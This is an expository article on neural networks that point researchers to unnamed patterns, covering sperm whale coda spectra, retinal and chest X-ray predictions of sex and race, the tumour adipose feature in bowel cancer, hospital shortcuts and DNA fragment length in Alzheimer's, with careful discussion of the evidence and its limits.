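Only the 43 unclassifiable objects could represent new kinds. O'Ryan and Gómez suggest that many may be jellyfish galaxies, but could not confirm this because the objects are not in dense clusters, where such galaxies normally occur. Others may not be galaxies. A strange shape in a single greyscale image is a reason to observe the object with other instruments, but does not on its own establish a new kind of object.

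### Vowel-like patterns in sperm whale clicks

Sperm whales exchange short series of clicks called codas, which biologists classify by the number and timing of the clicks. Beguš, Leban and Gero (2023), in *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference*, used a network to look for other properties that might carry information. They trained it on 2,209 recorded codas of five types. It has three parts:

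1. A generator turns 95 random numbers and a code of five binary digits into a sound.
2. A second network learns to tell these sounds from real codas, and the generator learns to fool it.
3. A third network tries to work out the code from the sound, and training rewards the generator when it succeeds.

The generator therefore has to use its five digits for differences that are clear in the sound and also occur in real codas. To find out what each digit did, the researchers raised it as high as 12.5, though its highest value in training was 1. They generated 2,500 sounds at each setting and measured what changed.

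One digit mainly controlled the number of clicks. This is reassuring because biologists already considered that number important. The generator also produced codas with more clicks than any in its training data, and spaced those clicks more regularly, as real whales do in longer codas. Another digit raised the average frequency of the clicks, and a third affected how much the frequency varied within a coda. Earlier research had not treated either property as meaningful.

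The network did not label these properties, so Beguš and colleagues had to decide which ones to measure, and they list this as a limitation. If the generator had used a digit for a property they didn't think to measure, they would have missed it.

The result led the researchers back to the recordings. *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas* (Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of coda that can have the same number and timing of clicks. The sound energy of each click peaks at one frequency in the kind called "a" and at two in the kind called "i". The peaks can also rise or fall from click to click, much as the sound changes within a human diphthong. *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new* (Science News) reports that people can hear the difference once the silences between clicks are removed. This would be an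 unnamed pattern that people can grasp after a model has led them to it, like the chess concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero.

Several marine biologists objected. Luke Rendell, who has studied sperm whales for more than 30 years, told Science News that the comparison with vowels is "completely nonsense". Each click consists of several pulses in quick succession, which can create ripples in a recording that resemble the reported pattern. Rendell thinks the team did too little to rule this out. Beguš replied that the same pattern appears in recordings that other laboratories made with different equipment, though the team had not yet published that work. Stephanie King suggested that the pattern may reflect how alert or relaxed a whale is, and Shane Gero, a member of the team, agreed that it might. Denise Herzing objected to the word "vowel" but thought the pattern was well worth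 exploring.

The blog post *how articulate are the whales* reanalysed the published data. Its author expected the two categories to depend on arbitrary settings in the analysis, but of the many alternatives tried, more than half left at least 90% of the peak counts unchanged. The author accepted that the categories were real but argued that whales do not produce them deliberately. Each click lasts at most five milliseconds, which is too short for muscles to shape it. A second peak could instead form when sound that leaves the head directly interferes with sound that first reflects off an air sac. In 22% of codas, the clicks do not all have the same pattern, which the author took as further evidence of interference.

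Commenters pointed out that a whale could adjust its anatomy in the tens or hundreds of milliseconds between clicks, rather than during a click. The author answered that this would still be about as fast as human speech, and that nobody has identified the muscles involved. A whale could also control an interference pattern, so the physical explanation does not show whether the sounds are deliberate.

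The team published further evidence in *The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels* (Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues, 2026). How often the "a" and "i" kinds occur depends on the type of coda. National Geographic's *We’re one step closer to understanding the sperm whale ‘alphabet’* reports that one common type is split evenly between "a" and "i", while "a" is more common in other types. Codas of the "a" kind also last significantly longer than those of the "i" kind. The team argues that these regularities would not appear if the peaks were a random by-product of clicking.

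These regularities make random noise an unlikely explanation, but a whale's level of arousal could affect its choice of coda, the coda's length and the peaks all at once. There is fairly good evidence that the recordings contain two kinds of coda that biologists had not described, but weaker evidence that whales control the difference. No experiment has shown that whales respond to it. Gero's team is now recording where whales are and what they are doing when they make each kind of coda.

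## Medical images: signals doctors had not noticed

The networks that searched proteins and whale codas trained mostly without labels, but a network can also find an unnamed pattern when people label something else. Medical researchers often label each image with an outcome, such as how long the patient lived, without describing the features that might predict it. The network then learns to predict the outcome from any features it finds in the image. Discovery requires an input that records more than anyone has described and a network that can use all of it. A pathologist's list of measurements, such as tumour size and grade, would not be enough, because every entry already has a name.

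Training a network on outcome labels narrows the search to patterns that help predict the outcome. These can include patterns that come from the scanner rather than the patient.

Researchers usually score these networks by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen patient with the trait higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect network gets 1.

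### Sex and age in photographs of the eye

Doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on such photographs from 284,335 patients. The labels came from the patients' records and included sex, age, smoking and blood pressure.

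The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 in patients kept out of training, although nobody had thought that a retinal photograph showed a person's sex. Their age estimates were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for always guessing the mean age. They were less accurate for smoking (an AUC of 0.71) and barely better than guessing for body-mass index.

Poplin and colleagues also trained a network to predict heart attacks and similar events within five years. Its AUC was 0.70, close to the 0.72 of a standard risk calculator. But predictions from just age, sex, blood pressure, body-mass index and smoking also reached 0.72, and adding the network's prediction raised this only to 0.73. These figures are imprecise because only 105 patients in the test had such an event, but they suggest that doctors could already get much of the information the network used by other means.

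The researchers made heatmaps highlighting the parts of a photograph that matter most for a prediction. Three ophthalmologists looked at 100 maps for each trait without knowing the trait. They agreed that the maps for sex highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, in 78% of cases and the blood vessels in 71%. The maps for systolic blood pressure highlighted the vessels in 98% of cases, while almost every map for body-mass index was diffuse.

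A heatmap shows a doctor which part of an image to examine, but doesn't identify the feature that matters there. The optic disc might differ between men and women in size, colour or the path of its vessels, and the map would look much the same in each case. The heatmap technique also required a different network design, so the maps came from separate, smaller networks, and the more accurate networks may have used other clues. To name the pattern, someone would have to propose a measurable difference and show that people can use it to tell the sexes apart in new photographs.

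### Race in X-rays

Radiologists generally assume they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reports that neural networks did so with high accuracy. The labels were patients' self-reported race, which the researchers treat as a social category, not a genetic one.

They then tested the obvious explanations by checking how well other information predicted race, and by degrading the images.

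| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays of new patients from the same source as the training images | 0.97–0.99 |
| Chest X-rays from a different source | 0.91–0.98 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Chest X-rays without the brightest areas, such as bone | 0.94–0.96 |
| Chest X-rays with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
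| Blurred chest X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |

None of the recorded traits predicted race nearly as well as the X-rays themselves. A ninth of the image was usually enough for almost the same accuracy, so the information was not confined to one place. The researchers also filtered out everything except fine detail, until the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. Networks trained on these images still predicted race well. In this respect, the pattern resembles the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs.

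However, when the researchers trained a network on data in which each group had the same mix of diseases, the AUC fell to 0.75. Disease may therefore contribute more than the diagnoses alone suggest, although balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, which can also lower accuracy.

In an earlier version of the work, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the researchers trained a network to detect disease in chest X-rays, without using race labels. They then froze the network and fitted a new final layer to predict race from its features. This layer reached an AUC of 0.86, so training for disease detection had produced features that predict race. As with the probes for chess concepts in AlphaZero, this does not show that the network used those features for its diagnoses.

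Gichoya and colleagues cite research in which networks wrongly classified Black patients and women as healthy from their chest X-rays more often than they did white patients and men. A network's possible reliance on race is a practical worry because a radiologist who cannot see race in the image could not tell that the network was using it. By May 2024, US regulators had approved 671 AI devices for radiology, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*.

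Researchers still disagree about whether the pattern lies in patients' bodies or in how hospitals make the images. Gichoya and colleagues argued against the second explanation because race prediction still worked on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment. But Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, later found that the settings used to take an X-ray affect how well a network recognises race, and that correcting for them reduces missed diagnoses in underserved groups.

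*RadDiff* (2026) goes further and attributes race prediction largely to non-biological causes. The researchers trained a network on 15,000 chest X-rays, a third each from white, Asian and Black patients. They then took the X-rays of white and Asian patients that the network classified with more than 95% confidence, and used a system to describe in words how the two sets differed. The differences it described were more about context than anatomy. This method can suggest which clues the network might be using, but it does not measure how accurate the network would be without them. The two positions are partly compatible, because one machine can take images with many different settings.

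So the X-rays contain a pattern that predicts self-reported race but that experts could not detect. Nobody has isolated it, and it may be several faint clues combined.

### A pattern where tumours meet fat

The best-documented case of doctors learning a feature from a neural network involves bowel cancer. After surgery, a pathologist examines thin, stained slices of the tumour under a microscope. The findings help doctors decide who should have chemotherapy, but patients at the same stage of the disease often have very different outcomes.

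Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a network to predict survival from scanned slides. They used 3,652 cases from Graz, in Austria, to develop it. One network first located the tumour on each slide, and a second took 16 random patches from the area and combined them into a single risk score f. Training made the following fraction as large as possible for each patient i who died of the cancer:

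e^f(i) / Σ e^f(j)

The sum runs over every patient j whom doctors were still following when patient i died, including i. If three patients remain and all have a score of 0, the fraction is one third. If the patient who dies has a score of 1 and the others 0, it rises to 0.58. The network therefore learns to give higher scores to patients who die sooner, though no one tells it what to look for in the tissue.

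The network predicted death from the cancer within five years with an AUC of 0.70 on one set of new patients and 0.69 on a second set from later years. Adding its score to nine standard facts, such as age and how far the cancer had spread, raised the AUC by 0.04 to 0.06. Those nine facts explained only 18% of the variation in the network's scores, so most of the variation came from something else.

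The researchers looked for it in four steps:

1. They used another network, trained to judge whether images look alike, to sort patches of tumour into 200 groups.
2. They measured how much of each group every patient's slides contained. Together, these amounts explained 73–80% of the variation in the risk scores.
3. They averaged the risk scores of the patches in each group.
4. They showed pathologists sample patches from the ten groups that best explained the scores, and asked them to describe what they saw.

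One group had an average score of 2.76, while the next highest group averaged 0.97. Invasion of blood or lymph vessels, a well-known danger sign, averaged 1.03. The pathologists described the top group as small clusters of abnormal-looking tumour cells next to fat, and the researchers named this pattern the tumour adipose feature, or TAF. The amount of TAF in a patient's slides predicted survival with an AUC of 0.66, almost as well as the whole network, which had an AUC of 0.68.

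One of the ten groups consisted mainly of out-of-focus patches, and the network gave these a low risk score. Most of them also showed less aggressive tumour, so the blur may have been incidental.

TAF is related to tumour depth, which pathologists already grade, because fat surrounds the bowel and a tumour that touches it has usually grown through the muscular wall. But TAF still predicted survival among tumours of the same depth category, so it added information beyond that category. Wulczyn and colleagues also noted that TAF resembled tumours with ragged edges, which pathologists already knew about.

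### Whether pathologists could use it

Wulczyn and colleagues first checked whether people could recognise the feature. Five people sorted 200 patches, half of which showed TAF. The two pathologists were right 87.0% and 90.5% of the time, and the three people from other backgrounds scored between 90.0% and 95.5%.

*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, by L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, tested whether pathologists could score patients for TAF and whether those scores predicted outcomes. Scoring a patient is harder than recognising TAF in a patch. The study covered 258 patients from a hospital in Monza, Italy. Two pathologists studied example images and then examined the original glass slides under an ordinary microscope, without knowing the patients' outcomes. They recorded whether TAF was absent, present in one area, present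 in several areas or widespread.

At first, they chose the same score out of four in 72% of cases. They agreed on whether TAF was widespread in 90% of cases, which is comparable to agreement on features that pathologists have scored for years.

The next table gives hazard ratios, which compare the death rates of two groups. A ratio of 2 means that patients in one group die at twice the rate of those in the other. All the ratios are adjusted for cancer stage, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

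| Amount of TAF | Death from any cause | Death from the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Several areas or widespread, compared with less | 1.55 (1.07–2.25) | 1.86 (0.95–3.62) |
| One area, compared with none | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
| Several areas, compared with none | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| Widespread, compared with none | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

The first row shows the main test, chosen in advance. The result was statistically significant for deaths from any cause but narrowly missed significance for deaths from the cancer, of which there were only 36. Almost all of the effect comes from widespread TAF. The result is encouraging, but it comes from two readers at one hospital.

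Wulczyn and Liu (2023), in *Learning from deep learning*, call this the first demonstration, to their knowledge, that medical experts can learn a new prognostic feature from machine learning. But in the same year that the network's finding appeared, pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, described a very similar pattern that they had found by eye. In this pattern, which they called SARIFA, tumour cells touch fat cells directly, with no scar-like tissue or inflammation between them.

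In *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (2024), Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, who included members of both teams, compared the network's grouping, TAF, with the human definition, SARIFA. Of 175 published TAF patches, 67% also showed SARIFA, including all 25 of the most typical ones. None of 125 patches without TAF did. They then examined 138 cancers without SARIFA in an American collection and found TAF in about a third. Those patients did not fare significantly worse than the rest. This may mean that direct contact between tumor and fat cells is what matters, and that the human definition is more precise than the network's grouping. However, a sample of this size could miss a moderate effect.

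There is now much more evidence for the human version. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, 2026) pooled seven groups of patients, 5,932 people in all. Those with SARIFA died of their cancer at 1.77 times the rate of those without it (range 1.55 to 2.01). Every study looked back at old cases, and some of the people who pooled the results had also introduced the marker. Several of the researchers who discovered TAF also worked on *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* (Krogue and colleagues), which used a network to predict whether bowel cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. One of the patterns the network relied on was related to TAF and showed fat and inflamed tissue with occasional tumour cells. Some of the slides came from the same biobank in Graz, so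 this is not independent confirmation.

The pathologists in Augsburg worked independently of the network, so the overlap between SARIFA and TAF makes it very likely that the pattern is real. TAF is good evidence that a network can lead people to a useful feature that was not in the textbooks, but the overlap also shows that experts could find this one without a network.

### Networks that recognise the hospital

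A network can also predict an outcome for reasons that have nothing to do with the patient's body. The review *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes networks that appeared to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but had learned to recognise where the X-rays were taken. Networks built to detect COVID-19 did the same. Hospitals differ in their equipment, their image processing and how ill their patients are, so knowing the hospital helps predict the diagnosis.

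A network can score well by using such a shortcut. Suppose one hospital contributes 1,000 X-rays, of which 200 show pneumonia, and another contributes 1,000, of which 20 do. A network that recognises only the hospital gives every image from the first hospital a higher score than any image from the second. Its AUC across both hospitals is 0.73, which is higher than the bowel cancer network achieved by examining tumours, but within either hospital it is 0.5, no better than chance.

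Training on more images from the same two hospitals would not help, because the shortcut would keep working. A test on new patients from those hospitals would not reveal the shortcut either.

### Separating a signal from a shortcut

The most direct test is to try the network at a hospital that supplied none of the training images. The network in the example would have no useful signal there. Gichoya and colleagues ran this test for race, and their networks passed. Poplin and colleagues tested their networks on two collections of retinal photographs, but both collections had also supplied training images, so only the patients were new. Even a network that passes may be relying on a shortcut that many hospitals share. For instance, if most hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, signs of that machine in the image will predict illness almost everywhere.

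Researchers can also alter the images to see what a network relies on. If accuracy collapses when they cover a corner that contains a printed marker, the network was probably using the marker. No single region mattered for predicting race, which rules out a clue confined to one spot but not one spread across the whole image. Sutariya and Petersen (2026) found in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* that one alteration, cropping chest X-rays to a box around the lungs, can also make diagnoses depend less on race without making them less accurate.

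A third approach compares patients who are alike in every way that might explain the result. Gichoya and colleagues predicted race with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99 within groups of similar body-mass index, and of at least 0.91 among X-rays with no sign of disease. The comparison of tumours of equal depth was the same kind of check for TAF. But researchers can match patients only on recorded information, and hospitals may not record the setting or habit that explains the result.

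The last test is to teach the feature to people and see whether their scores predict the outcome in new patients. TAF passed this test at a hospital in another country, with pathologists who did not know the outcomes. They worked from glass slides rather than scans, so a scanner artifact is very unlikely. A feature that people cannot learn to see may still be a real signal rather than a shortcut, but researchers then have to rely on the other three tests.

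### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

A more recent report applies the same approach to blood samples instead of images. Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente, an AI neuroscience company, trained a model called Pleiades on human DNA sequences and on methylation, chemical tags that help control which genes are active. The company built a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease, using blood from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

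In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, Goodfire, a company that makes tools for inspecting models, used a sparse autoencoder to study what the classifier relied on. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine followed the length of the DNA fragments. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, since earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's.

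They then tested the idea without Pleiades. They computed seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, kept the 11 of these 2,478 candidates that were most consistently useful, and fitted a simple statistical model. On 25 people from a separate study, they compared it with similar models that used other information:

| Information | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
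| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated share of DNA from each cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The result is suggestive because the fragment-length model did better than guessing on people from a different study. But with 25 people the intervals overlap widely, so the data do not establish that fragment length works better than methylation. Cancer researchers already use fragment lengths to look for tumours, so only the link to Alzheimer's is new.

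Goodfire warns that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. Inspecting the model cannot settle this, because a classifier would use a difference in blood handling as readily as a difference in biology. The model did no better than guessing on people with Parkinson's disease (an AUC of 0.51). This is evidence against a general sign of brain disease, but it does not rule out a difference in how the Alzheimer's samples were collected or handled.

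The same investigators ran the test on the separate group of patients. Goodfire also presents Prima Mente as a customer, so both companies have an interest in the result. The trade publication GEN reports that Pleiades detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with 89% success, but that figure measures the model's accuracy, not the role of fragment length. Goodfire says that validation in larger groups is under way. In a convincing validation, another laboratory would draw, store and sequence blood from patients and healthy people in the same way, with the 11 measures fixed beforehand.
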